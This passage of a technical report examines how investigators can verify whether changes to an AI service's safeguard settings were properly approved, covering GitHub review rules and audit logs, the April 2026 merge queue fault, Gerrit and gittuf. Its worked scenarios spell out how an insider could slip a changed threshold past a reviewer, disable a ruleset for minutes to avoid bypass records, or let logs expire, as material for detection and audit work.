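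### Bob approves 0.60 and Alice pushes 0.80

The swap described earlier, in which Alice changes the number after Bob's approval, would run like this on GitHub:

```
10:00  Alice opens the pull request   commit 1   0.50 -> 0.60
10:20  Bob approves                   commit 1
10:26  Alice pushes again             commit 2   0.50 -> 0.80
10:30  Alice presses the merge button
```

With stale-approval dismissal on, GitHub compares the two diffs at 10:26 and dismisses Bob's approval. Alice's click at 10:30 has no effect. If Bob then reads the new number and accepts it, his second review is recorded against commit 2. His first review now has the state "dismissed", and the timeline keeps the earlier verdict and the commit that caused the dismissal. These records stay with the pull request, so the investigator finds the same information after a week or a year.

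Because dismissal is off and there is no rule about the latest push, the merge goes through at 10:30. The Open Source Security Foundation's recommendation *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker can use these settings to slip in dangerous code just before a merge. The pull request shows one approval from Bob, dated ten minutes before the merge, so anyone who checks whether a second person approved in time will conclude that one did.

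Bob's review is recorded against commit 1, but commit 2 was merged. A week later, the investigator can see this from the commit IDs, ask Bob about it while he still remembers, and search the audit log for anyone who recently switched dismissal off. After a year, the IDs are still there, and she can infer that dismissal was off, because otherwise GitHub would have dismissed Bob's approval, unless the software failed or someone bypassed the setting. But she can no longer learn from the log who switched it off or when.

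The investigator may also have trouble recovering the number Bob saw. If Alice added commit 2 on top of commit 1, the pull request's history includes both. If she amended commit 1 instead, the investigator may have commit 1's ID but not its contents.

A mismatch between the IDs can have an innocent cause. If Alice rebases her branch onto a newer main branch without changing her edit, every commit ID changes, but GitHub can keep the approval. A script can easily compare the ID in the last approval with the final commit for every pull request the company has ever merged, leaving a person to review only the few that differ in content.

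### An administrator switches the rule off for three minutes

Carol administers the repository. Alice's pull request sets the threshold to 0.80, nobody has approved it, and the two of them want it live tonight. Carol could bypass the rule if she is on the bypass list, but that leaves an entry under her name. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) describes a page that charts bypasses over time and ranks the people who use them most. She edits the ruleset instead, as GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* suggests administrators do when a rule causes trouble:

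```
18:02  Carol sets the ruleset to "Disabled"
18:04  Carol merges Alice's pull request
18:05  Carol sets the ruleset back to "Active"
```

At 18:04 there was no rule to break, so the merge shouldn't appear as a bypass. A security team that watches only the dashboard will miss it. If the company kept no copies of its logs, the investigator finds the following:

| Evidence | A week later | A year later |
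|---|---|---|
| Pull request | No approval; Carol merged at 18:04 | The same |
| Merge commit | GitHub's signature, "Verified" | The same |
| Rules page | "Active", one approval required | Whatever the rule is by then |
| Rule suites | No bypass for this merge | Beyond the reach of the search filter |
| Audit log | Two edits by Carol, at 18:02 and 18:05, with the old and new status | Nothing; the entries lasted 180 days |

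After a week, the investigator can nearly prove the case, because the two edits to the rule come before and after the merge and all three entries are under Carol's account. After a year, the investigator can still show that nobody approved the change, but not how it was merged without approval. Carol may have disabled the rule or used a bypass, or the company may have introduced the rule a month after the merge, in which case she didn't violate it.

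GitHub also keeps a history of each ruleset in the organisation's settings, where administrators can view and restore earlier versions. The investigator should check this history and how far back it goes. For branch protection, she relies on the audit log, which has separate types of entry for changes to the required number of approvals, to stale-approval dismissal and to the exemption for administrators.

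Carol and Alice could make the pull request look better than this. GitHub accepts reviews after a merge, so Carol can ask Bob the next morning to approve the change that is already live. The page then shows an approval, and only the timestamps show that it came too late. Alternatively, Carol can leave the ruleset active and switch off only the dismissal of stale approvals. Alice gets a real approval for 0.60, pushes 0.80 while the setting is off, and merges. A year later, the pull request has an approval from a second person, given before the merge, under a ruleset that was active throughout, and only the commit IDs show that the approval was for an earlier commit.

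### Whether to trust the platform's log

The argument for trusting GitHub's records is that the people under suspicion usually can't forge or alter them. Alice can't create a review from Bob's account without his credentials. Nobody can delete a submitted review through GitHub's API, and editing one changes the comment but not the verdict. Owners can search, export and stream the audit log, but GitHub offers them no way to change an entry. The entries can also include the person's identity in the company's login system and the country they acted from, which makes it harder for Alice to pass off a second account as Bob. GitHub also has no stake in whether a customer's change to a classifier threshold had a second approver.

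Most of the objections to relying on these records concern people with more power than Alice. An organisation owner who exports the audit log for an outside auditor can first filter it by person, repository or date, and anyone can edit the exported text file. If the auditor watches the owner run the search, the owner can't edit the results unnoticed and has much less room to filter them selectively. If the company hosts GitHub on its own machines, no disinterested outsider protects the records.

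GitHub's software can also fail to enforce a review rule. Until June 2023, a protected branch that required reviews could accept a merge with no approved pull request behind it, even if nobody had tampered with anything, because GitHub combined approvals from separate pull requests. An investigator looking at a merge from before then can't assume that it was approved because the rule was on, and has to look for the approval itself.

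The log is strong evidence in a dispute about Alice or Bob if the events are from the past few months and the log is on GitHub's own servers. An investigator would need a specific reason to doubt it. It is much weaker evidence for older changes, or where an owner is involved. The company can address both weaknesses by streaming the log to a storage system that the owners can't alter. Smaller companies without GitHub's enterprise plan can use webhooks, which are messages that GitHub sends to a server of the customer's choice whenever an event occurs. Either way, the company decides how long to keep the copies, but it has to start the copying before the disputed change is made.

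### Gerrit keeps the votes in the repository

Most of these difficulties arise because GitHub keeps reviews in its own database, outside the Git repository.

Gerrit, a review system that Google's developers built for the Android project, does it the other way. For every proposed change, it keeps a separate line of Git commits that holds the review history. When Alice uploads a version of her change, which Gerrit calls a patch set, the server adds a commit with the version's number and the hash of her code. When Bob votes +2, the usual sign of approval, the server adds another commit, whose message contains lines like these:

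```
Patch-set: 1
Label: Code-Review=+2
```

If Alice then uploads 0.80 as patch set 2, Bob's vote stays recorded on patch set 1. Whether Gerrit also counts it for the new version depends on the project's settings, which commonly carry a vote over when the new version is only a rebase. The investigator can look up the hash for each patch set and see the version Bob voted on.

Gerrit also keeps a project's review rules in Git, on a configuration branch. If Carol relaxed the rule there and restored it three minutes later, she would leave two commits, each with the old and the new text. Git has no 180-day limit, so both would still be there a year later.

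An ordinary copy of a Gerrit repository doesn't include the review history, but someone with the right permission can fetch it, and a full mirror contains it. A company could give an auditor such a mirror every month. If anyone later rewrote Bob's votes, the company's history would no longer match the auditor's copy.

A mirror can't prove that Bob cast the vote. The Gerrit server writes the commit on his behalf, usually identifying him by an account number, and he signs nothing. An administrator with access to the server's disk could add a +2 in his name before the next mirror, and it would look like any other vote.

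## GitHub's April 2026 merge queue fault: approved changes that merged as something else

For more than four and a half hours on 23 April 2026, GitHub's merge queue, a feature that merges approved pull requests automatically, sometimes combined changes with the main branch incorrectly. This undid other changes that people had already reviewed and merged. An investigator who compares Bob's approved commit with the merged one normally assumes that GitHub combined the change with the main branch correctly.

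### How a merge queue works

Two changes can each pass their tests and still break the service together. A company can prevent this by requiring every branch to be up to date before it merges, but in a busy repository each merge then forces everyone else to update and test again. A merge queue does this work for them. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, anyone with write permission can add a pull request that has passed the checks branch protection requires. If two pull requests join, GitHub proceeds as follows:

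1. It creates a temporary branch containing the latest main branch and pull request 1.
2. It creates another containing the latest main branch, pull request 1 and pull request 2.
3. It asks the company's test system to test both branches.
4. If both pass, it merges the temporary branch that contains both changes.

If pull request 1 fails its tests, GitHub removes it and rebuilds the other branch without it. GitHub also rebuilds the branches if someone moves a later pull request to the front. The combination of files that goes live can therefore change after every reviewer has finished, and only the automated tests check it. An optional setting weakens that check by letting a pull request that failed its own tests merge if the last one in its group passes. A change that breaks a classifier test could then merge because a later change makes the test pass again.

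Administrators can merge a change without going through the queue if the branch's settings allow it, according to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*. In October, GitHub (2026) began recommending a new interface that lets a program queue a pull request or merge it directly, bypassing rules if the program has permission. An investigator therefore has to find out how a change was merged before she can say what GitHub checked.

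### What the queue records

The queue adds several records to the ones that a pull request already has. When a group is ready for testing, GitHub sends the test system a merge-group event that contains the hash of the exact commit to test (GitHub, 2022). GitHub also keeps an activity record for each repository, and docs.rs' *openapi-github 0.1.0* lists the record's fields.

| Record | What it contains | What it shows about approval |
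|---|---|---|
| Review entry | Bob's account, verdict, time and a commit ID | Bob approved the pull request, normally at that commit |
| Pull request timeline | The merge, or the reason GitHub removed the pull request from the queue | Nothing beyond the reviews it lists |
| Merge-group event | The hash of the combined commit | Nothing |
| Test results | Pass or fail for the combined commit | Nothing |
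| Activity record | Branch, commits before and after, time, type of activity, account | Nothing |

The combined commit has a different hash from the pull request's own commit, so Bob's review doesn't contain the hash of the commit that GitHub tested. The event isn't reliable evidence of who queued the change either. GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* says that the sender field can contain "ghost", a placeholder account, when GitHub can't match the event to a user.

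### The fault of 23 April

GitHub's status page notice, *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), lists the affected period as 16:05 to 20:43 UTC. GitHub first posted at 19:50 that it was investigating "degraded performance", then at 19:58 that it had found the cause and was reversing the change. The fault was still present at 21:18 in the edition that stores customers' data in a region they choose, so the published end time is too early for those customers.

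The main account is a post by Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer. The fault affected only pull requests that were squash-merged through the queue in groups of more than one. Later merges then undid changes from earlier ones. Fedorov said the fault did not affect ordinary merges, rebases, or anything merged outside the queue, although the first notices on the status page had included rebases.

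In its analysis of the cause, quoted by The Stack, GitHub attributed the fault to new code that changed how the queue worked out the merge base. GitHub had meant to keep this code behind a flag for an unreleased feature, but the flag didn't cover every code path that led to it. Most of the existing tests used groups with a single pull request, where the fault didn't appear.

GitHub's monitoring missed the fault because it checked whether the service was running, and the service was running normally. Customers noticed that code had disappeared and contacted support. Oleg writes in *GitHub Merge Queue Incident* that GitHub discovered the fault about three hours and 33 minutes after the faulty code went live. Oleg also quotes a user with around 20 pull requests that GitHub had marked as merged although their changes weren't on the branch.

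Fedorov gives the final count as 658 repositories and 2,092 pull requests. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, had earlier put the number of pull requests at 2,804, about 0.07% of the more than four million merged that day. Fedorov explained that the first assessment was deliberately conservative and so came out "slightly higher", though 2,804 is about a third more than 2,092. The repository count rose instead. Oleg gives 230 repositories with the same 2,092 pull requests, and GitHub updated the repository figure in Fedorov's post on 28 April. A company that didn't hear from GitHub in the first days therefore couldn't safely assume that its code was intact.

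Daigle's percentage also makes the fault look rarer than it was for the people exposed to it. Most of the four million merges may not have used the queue. Neither Daigle nor Fedorov gave the more useful figure, which is the share of squash merges in groups of two or more that went wrong. An engineer at Modal, one of the affected companies, made a similar complaint in Gergely's article in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

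GitHub still had every commit in storage, but the main branches had the wrong contents. Fedorov wrote that GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically. Customers had to find the missing code in their Git history and restore it by hand.

Anyone who looks up the date later could also find the wrong incident. The April availability report from GitHub (2026) mentions Fedorov's post in its introduction but omits the merge queue fault from its list of ten incidents. For 23 April, it lists a network failure from 16:03 to 17:30 UTC and states that all repositories were unaffected. That statement refers to the network failure, which overlapped almost exactly with the first hour and a half of the merge fault.

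### Two approved changes in one group

Suppose the threshold is 0.50. Alice lowers it to 0.40 so that the service blocks more, and Bob approves her change. Dan, starting from the same version of the main branch, rewrites a line of the system prompt, and Erin approves his change. Both pull requests enter the queue in one group, with Alice's first.

Call the version they both started from B, Alice's merged commit M1, Dan's approved commit P2 and Dan's merged commit M2. To add Dan's change to M1, Git does a three-way merge. It compares M1 and P2 with their merge base and applies a simple rule to each part of the files:

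- If only one side differs from the base, take that side.
- If both sides made the same change, take it.
- If they made different changes, report a conflict.

With the correct base, B, Dan's threshold is unchanged, so Git keeps Alice's 0.40. If the software mistakenly uses M1 as the base, Alice's side has no changes and Dan's side appears to have changed the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50, so Git takes Dan's 0.50.

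| Version | Threshold | Prompt line |
|---|---|---|
| B, the common starting point | 0.50 | Old |
| M1, after Alice's merge | 0.40 | Old |
| P2, the commit Erin approved | 0.50 | New |
| M2, merged from the correct base B | 0.40 | New |
| M2, merged from the wrong base M1 | **0.50** | New |

The merge produces no conflict, because only one side seems to have changed anything. An output with a score of 0.45 reaches the user, even though Bob agreed that the service should block it. If Alice had added a test to check that the threshold is 0.40, the faulty merge would have removed that test too, and the remaining tests would pass.

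Using M1 as the base is one mistake that would produce the result GitHub described. It would also explain how a small pull request could do a lot of damage, since the merge would undo everything added to the main branch after Dan started work. Trunk's *What Happens If a Merge Queue Builds on the Wrong Commit* reports a pull request that added 29 lines and removed 34 when its reviewer approved it, but landed as a commit that added 245 and removed 1,137. Trunk sells a competing merge queue and uses the incident to advertise it, but the example fits GitHub's account. Trunk's explanation of the cause is less reliable. Trunk says GitHub built the temporary branches from the point where each author had started, and doesn't mention that the fault needed a group of more than one pull request.

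Both pull requests still look normal. Alice's page shows Bob's approval and a merge, and M1 does contain 0.40. Dan's page shows Erin's approval and a one-line edit to the prompt. The loosened threshold appears only in the comparison between M1 and M2, which nobody had a reason to open. A squash commit normally names the pull request's author, so anyone who finds the loosened threshold there could easily suspect Dan of hiding it in a routine prompt change.

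Nobody approved going back to 0.50. P2 contained that number only because Dan had not changed the line, and the comparison Erin saw showed only the prompt.

### Comparing expected with merged files

The investigator can find the error by doing the merge again herself and comparing tree hashes:

```
base      =  merge base of M1 and P2
expected  =  three-way merge of M1 and P2 from that base
check:       tree(M2) = tree(expected)
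```

Git's `merge-tree` command computes the expected tree without changing any branch. Here the expected tree would have a threshold of 0.40, while M2 has 0.50, so their hashes differ. She should compute each expected tree from the merged commit's actual parent, even if an earlier fault damaged that parent. Otherwise one bad merge would make every later one look wrong.

The simpler check, tree(M) = tree(P), would mislead her. When the software uses M1 as the base, it takes everything from Dan's side, so M2 contains exactly the same files as P2 and the hashes match. If the main branch has changed since Dan started and he hasn't updated his branch, a match probably means other people's work is missing.

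She needs the following data for each merge:

- M2 and its parent M1, which are in any full copy of the main branch.
- P2, the last commit in Dan's pull request. Because this was a squash merge, she has to get it from GitHub or from a copy the company kept.
- The merge event on the pull request, which ties M2 to Dan's change.
- Erin's review entry, to confirm that she approved P2 and not an earlier version.

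The activity record also helps, because its before and after commits show whether somebody moved the main branch by another route. If P2 is gone, she can still see that M2 changed the threshold, but she can't prove that Dan didn't ask for the change.

A script can run this comparison on every merge, but a person has to look at the mismatches it finds because some will be harmless. For example, different versions of Git can handle renamed files differently.

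In *merge queue is critical infrastructure*, Mergify, another merge queue vendor, recommends comparing the main branch byte for byte with the files that passed the tests. This would catch a change introduced between testing and merging. But Trunk says that in April GitHub tested the faulty temporary branch and then put its contents on the main branch. If so, the tested and merged files were identical, and the comparison would have found nothing. Recomputing the merge is safer because it doesn't rely on the queue's own output.

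### What Erin approved

The case makes it harder to say exactly what a reviewer approved. An approval on GitHub refers to a commit, but the reviewer reads a change, and neither one fully determines the files that go live, which also depend on the other changes in the group and on the software that combines them. Erin approved the right commit before production, under an active rule, and nobody altered the record, so an auditor who checks her approval against P2 finds that they match exactly.

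Erin's approval is evidence only about Dan's edit. She knew the company used a queue, so one could say she also approved whatever GitHub produced from that edit, and teams reasonably work this way for ordinary merges. But to extend her approval to the merged files, the investigator has to check the merge itself, or the company has to bind approvals to the tree hash of the expected result, as gittuf does.

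The investigator also has to check whether the repair was approved. According to The Stack, affected teams either merged the lost work again or used a force-push, which replaces the branch's history. A force-push could remove M2 from the main branch and leave Erin's pull request pointing to a commit that is no longer on that branch. A new pull request that restores 0.40 leaves a better record, because it gets its own approval and keeps the faulty merge visible. Either way, the investigator needs the deployment log to find out how long production ran at 0.50.

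### Why a fault is easier to reconstruct than tampering

The April fault changed the result of each merge but not its inputs. M1 and P2 were still stored, so anyone who had them could repeat the calculation. The fault affected groups of more than one pull request, merged by one method during a known period. GitHub could therefore search for affected commits across all its customers, and it later emailed them lists. Hundreds of repositories had the same problem on the same afternoon, so customers had little reason to suspect their own staff.

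Someone who tampers with a change can target a single merge and prepare the evidence in advance, and no other company would lose code and complain to GitHub. Recomputing the merge can't detect a missing or forged approval. When Carol switched the review rule off for three minutes, the merge was correct, so the expected and merged trees would match. Alice might also amend a commit so that the version Bob saw is hard to recover, or wait for the audit log to expire.

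Somebody who loosened a threshold that afternoon could also blame the fault for the change. The investigator can test that claim by repeating the merge with the wrong base. If the result matches M2 exactly, the fault explains the change. If M2 contains 0.80, which appears in none of the versions that went into the merge, a person must have put it there.

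## gittuf: approvals signed and stored with the code

Gerrit keeps Bob's vote in the repository, but the server writes the vote for him. gittuf, which Yelgundhalli and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, lets Bob sign his approval with his own key. It also keeps signed review rules and a signed log of every branch update in the repository. Anyone who can read the repository can check whether a change had enough approvals, without trusting GitHub's database or its administrators.

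The researchers assume that an attacker may control any developer, any bot or the platform itself. They want one honest person who runs the check to be able to detect a violation, even if all the others are compromised.

### The policy, the log and the approval

gittuf's policy starts with a root of trust, a file that lists the owners' keys and how many owners have to sign a new version. If the number is two, Carol can't change the rules alone. Owners sign each new version with keys from the previous one, so anyone who trusts the first version can follow the signatures to the latest. New readers have to get the first set of keys through another channel, or trust whatever the repository contains when they first copy it.

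Rule files sit below the root. Each rule identifies a branch, tag or folder, lists the keys that may change it, and sets a threshold, the number of those keys that have to sign. The owners can also delegate, for example by letting the head of the safety team decide who may edit `safeguards/` without giving that person any say over other folders.

According to gittuf's *design-document.md*, anyone may use their own key to change any part of the repository that no rule covers. If production runs from a branch that the owners forgot to protect, every change to that branch will pass gittuf's check.

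When Alice moves a branch, her gittuf program adds an entry to what is called the reference state log. The entry contains the branch's name, the commit it now points to and the hash of the previous entry, and the program signs it with her key. New policies and approvals get entries too. Developers keep their own copies of the log. If GitHub dropped Alice's entry, her copy would no longer match everyone else's, and GitHub couldn't re-create the entries her colleagues added after hers without their keys. GitHub could keep showing her an outdated log, but the researchers leave this attack out because she would soon hear from colleagues about changes she couldn't see.

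The log proves that Bob approved the change before Alice merged it, but not when he approved it, because the log's entries are Git commits and anyone can set a commit's date. An investigator still needs the deployment log to show that Bob approved the change before it reached production.

Bob's approval is an attestation, a signed statement that a program can read. It has three fields:

| Field | Value in Bob's approval | What Alice could do without it |
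|---|---|---|
| Branch name | `main` | Get approval for a change to a test branch, then use it on the main branch |
| Starting revision | Commit A, with the threshold at 0.50 | Reuse an old approval to bring back an earlier state |
| Target tree hash | The tree with the threshold at 0.80 | Change the number after Bob has approved |

Yelgundhalli and colleagues call the misuse in the second row a rewind attack. Suppose Bob approves a threshold of 0.80 in March, and the team lowers it to 0.30 after an incident in May. If the approval didn't record the starting revision, Alice could restore the March files in June and present Bob's old approval. Recording the revision prevents this because the approval is then valid only for a change that starts from commit A, and the main branch now points to a later commit.

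The third field contains a tree hash because Bob can't know the final commit's ID in advance, but he can calculate the merged files with `git merge-tree`. The approval therefore still matches after a squash merge if the files are the same. The approval is also a separate object, so Bob can add it without changing the commit he read, which avoids the timing problem of a "Reviewed-by" line.

### Checking Alice's change under a two-of-three rule

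Suppose the policy requires two signatures out of Alice, Bob and Carol for any change to the main branch. After Alice's change, the log contains these entries:

```
1  policy      main needs 2 of {Alice, Bob, Carol}
2  main        commit A, threshold 0.50
3  approvals   Bob: main, from A, to tree T80      signed by Bob
4  main        commit C, threshold 0.80            signed by Alice
```

An auditor has already verified the first three entries and now checks the fourth. The program works as follows:

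1. It finds the policy in force. Going back from entry 4, the latest policy is in entry 1. A policy that the owners adopt next week has no effect on this check.
2. It collects valid signatures. Alice signed entry 4 and her key is on the list, which makes one. The program then looks for earlier approvals of the same change and finds Bob's.
3. It excludes double counting by ignoring any approval from the key that signed entry 4. Bob used a different key, so the count is two.
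4. It compares the tree hash of commit C with the one Bob signed. Both are T80, so his signature counts and the change passes.

The condition for the main branch is:

number of different authorised keys that signed (main, A, tree(C)) ≥ 2

Alice's signature on the log entry counts as one of them. The rule gives these results in three cases:

| Case | Approval in the log | Threshold Alice pushes | Valid signatures | Result |
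|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob approved this change | Bob, for 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | Pass |
| Alice changed the value afterwards | Bob, for 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | Fail |
| Nobody else approved | Alice, for 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | Fail |

In the second case, both signatures are genuine, but Bob's is for a different tree. GitHub would have merged this change and shown an approval beside it if stale-approval dismissal was off. In the third case, Alice signs an approval herself to reach the required number, but the program doesn't count it because she also signed the log entry.

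A failed check doesn't undo the push. Someone with push access has to add a log entry that marks Alice's update and any later updates to the same branch as invalid, and then a new commit that restores the last valid files. Developers whose changes came after Alice's have to reapply them. The log keeps both the violation and the repair, which helps an investigator, but production may have run at 0.80 in the meantime. To prevent that, the deployment system has to run the check itself and refuse changes that fail.

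gittuf's design calls for each developer's program to verify new log entries whenever it fetches them, but according to the design document (last modified in May 2025), the program did not do this automatically. A company that installs gittuf but never runs the verification command will have a good record to check later, but it won't be warned about unapproved changes in the meantime.

### Measured costs and seven past attacks

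Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured gittuf's overhead on two large repositories, Git and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines). They wrote rules for each repository and created log entries for its past merges. For Kubernetes, they added 30 rules for separate folders, covering almost 12,000 files and involving more than 2,400 keys.

The extra data increased storage by between 0.70% and 3.62%. The highest figure is for the Git repository in its compressed form, which grew from 273 to 283 MiB. Verification times depended mostly on whether there were file rules:

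| Repository and rules | Average time per push | Time for 1,000 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Git, branch and tag rules | 0.0015 to 0.069 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Kubernetes, branch rule only | 0.022 to 0.095 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Kubernetes, branch and file rules | 0.29 to 0.59 seconds | 413 seconds |

File rules are slower to check because gittuf has to find which files each commit changed and who was allowed to change them. Even so, an auditor could check 1,000 Kubernetes pushes in about seven minutes. A repository of safeguard configuration would normally be much smaller, so computing time is unlikely to be a reason to reject gittuf. The experiment did not measure the demands on people's time, such as how often reviewers would have to sign again because the branch had moved.

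The researchers also considered seven past attacks on source code from a catalogue maintained by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry group. In one, attackers broke into the server that hosted the code of the programming language PHP and added two malicious commits under the names of two maintainers. With gittuf, the attackers would also have needed keys that the policy trusts, or control of everyone who ran gittuf's check. In another, someone took over an administrator's GitHub account at Gentoo, a Linux project, locked out the developers and pushed malicious changes. A policy that required signatures from several owners would have limited what the attacker could do with one stolen account.

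The remaining cases involved Juniper's firewall software, the Free Software Foundation's website, an attempted backdoor in the Linux kernel, the bot directory Top.gg, and the web framework Ruby on Rails. The researchers conclude that gittuf can protect against attacks like each of the seven.

They reached this conclusion by reasoning from accounts of the attacks, without re-enacting any of them. At least two of the attacks involved CVS, an older version-control system, so the conclusion is about what would have happened if the victims had used both Git and gittuf. They also selected attacks that typically got around a server's access controls, which is the problem they built gittuf to solve. The analysis makes a good case that gittuf helps against an outsider who breaks into the platform, but it is much less informative about two employees with valid keys who agree to break a rule.

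### Stolen keys, colluding signers and old history

A thief with Alice's key can produce one of the two signatures he needs. If he also has Bob's key, he can produce both, and his record will pass gittuf's checks just as a real one would. Once the owners discover the theft, they can publish a policy without the stolen keys. Signatures from before that policy remain valid, because gittuf checks each one against the policy in force at the time. This keeps Bob's honest approvals, but also the thief's changes until somebody identifies them and marks their log entries as invalid.

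In gittuf's design document, the rule against double counting compares keys. If Alice controls two keys on the list, she can sign the log entry with one and the approval with the other. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gittuf* shows that version 0.8.0 introduced an experimental policy format with support for "persons", which became the default in version 0.10.0. Grouping keys by person could prevent this, but only if the people who write the policy know that both keys are Alice's.

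If Alice and Bob agree to weaken the classifier and both sign, the change passes. It also passes if Bob signs `internal_use: true` without realising that it switches the classifier off. In both cases gittuf correctly reports that two authorised people signed these exact files. Two colluding owners could also sign a policy that requires only one approval. gittuf would accept it, but everyone who fetches the repository can see the new policy and who signed it.

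Until May 2026, one person could weaken the policy without any new signatures from the owners. GitHub's *gittuf's policy can be rolled back to prior valid versions* (2026), a security advisory, explains that gittuf accepted a log entry pointing to an old policy if enough of the current owners' keys had signed that policy. Suppose the main branch once needed one signature and now needs two. Carol, who can push to the log, points it to the old policy. Alice merges a change with only her own signature, and Carol then points the log back to the current policy. The effect is the same as switching off GitHub's review rule for a few minutes, except Carol's two entries stay in the log.

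Version 0.14.0 fixes this by numbering the policy files and checking that a file's number rises by one whenever the file changes. Owners must add the numbers to existing policies, and everyone who verifies the repository must upgrade. The Linux distribution Debian packaged a fixed version on 7 June (Debian, 2026). An investigator looking at older history should list all the policy entries herself and look for any return to an earlier version. Otherwise she may check a merge against the wrong rule and find no problem.

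gittuf also can't vouch for anything that happened before a company installed it. It assumes that earlier changes were valid. If someone raised the threshold to 0.80 without approval last year and the company installs gittuf today, 0.80 becomes the accepted starting point.

### Approvals on a moving branch

Bob's approval is for a change that starts from commit A. If Dan's new system prompt merges first, the main branch no longer points to A and Bob's approval is no longer valid, even though Dan edited a different file. Bob has to sign again, this time for a tree that includes Dan's prompt. GitHub usually lets an approval stand if the diff hasn't changed. gittuf's stricter rule means Bob signs the exact combination of files the branch will contain, but on a busy branch someone else may merge another change before his new signature can be used.

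A merge queue makes the problem worse because it combines changes after the reviewers have finished. It is therefore unclear whether gittuf would have flagged the April 2026 fault, when GitHub's queue undid approved changes. The following answer is inferred from gittuf's design and the simplified example of the fault, and has not been tested.

In that example, the main branch moves from B to M1 with Alice's threshold of 0.40, and then to M2, where the queue adds Dan's new prompt, which Erin approved, but wrongly restores 0.50. Assume that someone with an authorised key signs the log entries for the queue, so each update needs one more signature. The result depends on when Erin signs and on whether the log has an entry for each pull request or one for the whole group:

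| Log entries | What Erin signs | Faulty merge, 0.50 | Correct merge, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each pull request | Before the queue: from B to Dan's files | Flagged | Flagged |
| One for each pull request | After Alice's merge: from M1 to the expected files | Flagged | Passes |
| One for the group | Before the queue: from B to Dan's files | **Passes** | Flagged |
| One for the group | After the group forms: from B to the expected files | Flagged | Passes |

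The third row shows the worst outcome. Erin signs for Dan's files, which still have the old 0.50, and the faulty merge produces exactly those files. If the log shows the main branch going straight from B to M2, all three fields of her approval match. gittuf would then accept the faulty merge and reject the correct one, because nobody signed for it.

If each pull request has its own entry and Erin signs early, the faulty merge fails only because the main branch has moved to M1. A correct merge would fail for the same reason, so nobody would learn of the fault from the failure.

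gittuf would have distinguished the faulty merge from the correct one only if reviewers had signed the combined result after the queue had settled the order. They would also have had to calculate that result independently, since GitHub's faulty code could have given them the wrong tree to sign. Asking people to do this for every group would defeat much of the purpose of an automatic queue. A company could have a program sign again whenever a reviewer's diff is unchanged, but the second signature would then come from the program's key and no longer from Erin's.

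### Whose key signs an approval made on GitHub

Most reviewers approve by pressing a button on a website and don't want to run a separate signing command, so gittuf's developers provide an app for GitHub. When Bob approves a pull request, GitHub notifies the app, which writes an approval attestation into the repository. The app also adds a check to the pull request that shows whether the approvals satisfy the policy, according to gittuf's description. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hosts the app for public repositories, and a company can run its own copy.

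The app signs these attestations with its own key, not Bob's. The code in gittuf's *addgithubapp.go* adds the app's key to the root of trust, and gittuf uses it to verify approvals that come from GitHub pull requests. The signature proves that the app recorded an approval from Bob's GitHub account, so anyone who relies on it has to trust GitHub and whoever runs the app.

Letting the app sign for reviewers brings back some of the risks that gittuf removes when they sign for themselves. If someone takes over Bob's account, or if a compromised GitHub sends a false notification, the app will sign an approval that Bob never gave. Anyone with the app's key could sign approvals in any reviewer's name. If Carol administers the server that runs the company's copy of the app, she may be able to supply the second approval for her own changes.

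The app still improves on an ordinary GitHub record. The approval stays in the repository after GitHub's audit log expires and, as gittuf's website points out, after a move to another platform. Anyone who changed it later would have to rebuild the hash chain to hide the change, and the log would still differ from other people's copies. gittuf also has a command for recording that someone dismissed an approval on GitHub, so readers of the repository can see the dismissal too.

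The two arrangements give these answers to the five questions:

| Question | Bob signs with his own key | The app signs |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | Someone with Bob's key | Someone logged in as Bob, according to GitHub and the app |
| What exactly was approved? | One branch, starting revision and resulting tree | The change that the app recorded from GitHub's notification |
| Did approval come before production? | The log proves only that it came before the merge | The same |
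| Which rule was in force? | The signed policy that the log shows for that moment | The same |
| Who could have altered the record? | A forger needs Bob's key | A forger needs the app's key, Bob's account or control of GitHub |

A company could have the few people who approve changes to safeguard configuration sign with their own keys, preferably kept on hardware that the platform's administrators don't control, and let everyone else use the app.

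If Alice presses the merge button on GitHub's website, GitHub performs the merge, so her computer can't sign a log entry. Yelgundhalli and colleagues suggest that the next gittuf user who pushes to the branch could record her update, with an attestation of how the system had identified her. They left the details to future work.

### Project status and known users

gittuf is still in beta. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced its promotion to the foundation's second stage of maturity in June 2025, and OpenSSF still lists it there in 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 Supply Chain Integrity (SCI) WG* (2026), the developers were discussing compatibility with older versions before they would release version 1.0. They also planned a simpler interface and wanted to install the GitHub app on more repositories. Development has continued since then,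 and Debian now has version 0.15.0. The developers recommend trying gittuf alongside a platform's own review rules.

gittuf's developers use it on their own repository, and Yelgundhalli and colleagues report that other OpenSSF and CNCF projects use it too. The largest company known to have tried it is Bloomberg, the financial news and data firm, where security architect Dennis Roellke leads a pilot in several departments. He told NJIT, the university where one of gittuf's designers works, that his team was extending the pilot to larger and more varied groups of engineers. Neither the researchers nor NJIT names an AI company among the users.

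Use outside these projects appears to be small. The *gittuf* page on Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac and Linux software, listed 16 installations in 30 days and 45 in 90 days when version 0.12.0 was current. These figures exclude people who download the program directly or install it through Debian.

The log is also weaker when only some developers use gittuf. If Alice uses gittuf and Dan uses plain Git, Dan's pushes create no entries. Until a gittuf user next pushes to the same branch, the platform could move the branch back to an earlier commit without leaving a trace in the log. Reza Curtmola, one of the designers, told NJIT that real projects will have both kinds of user and that researchers still need to understand how this affects security.

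## SLSA Source Level 4 and Google's deployment check

gittuf's evidence is useful to people who can read the repository and run its check. A deployment system needs something quicker: a signed statement that a change met the company's rules, which a program can check before it releases the change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry standard that defines such statements. Version 1.2 added a set of levels for source code, and the highest, Source Level 4, requires a second person's agreement. Some of SLSA's ideas come from Binary Authorization for Borg, a check that Google runs before software starts on its own machines.

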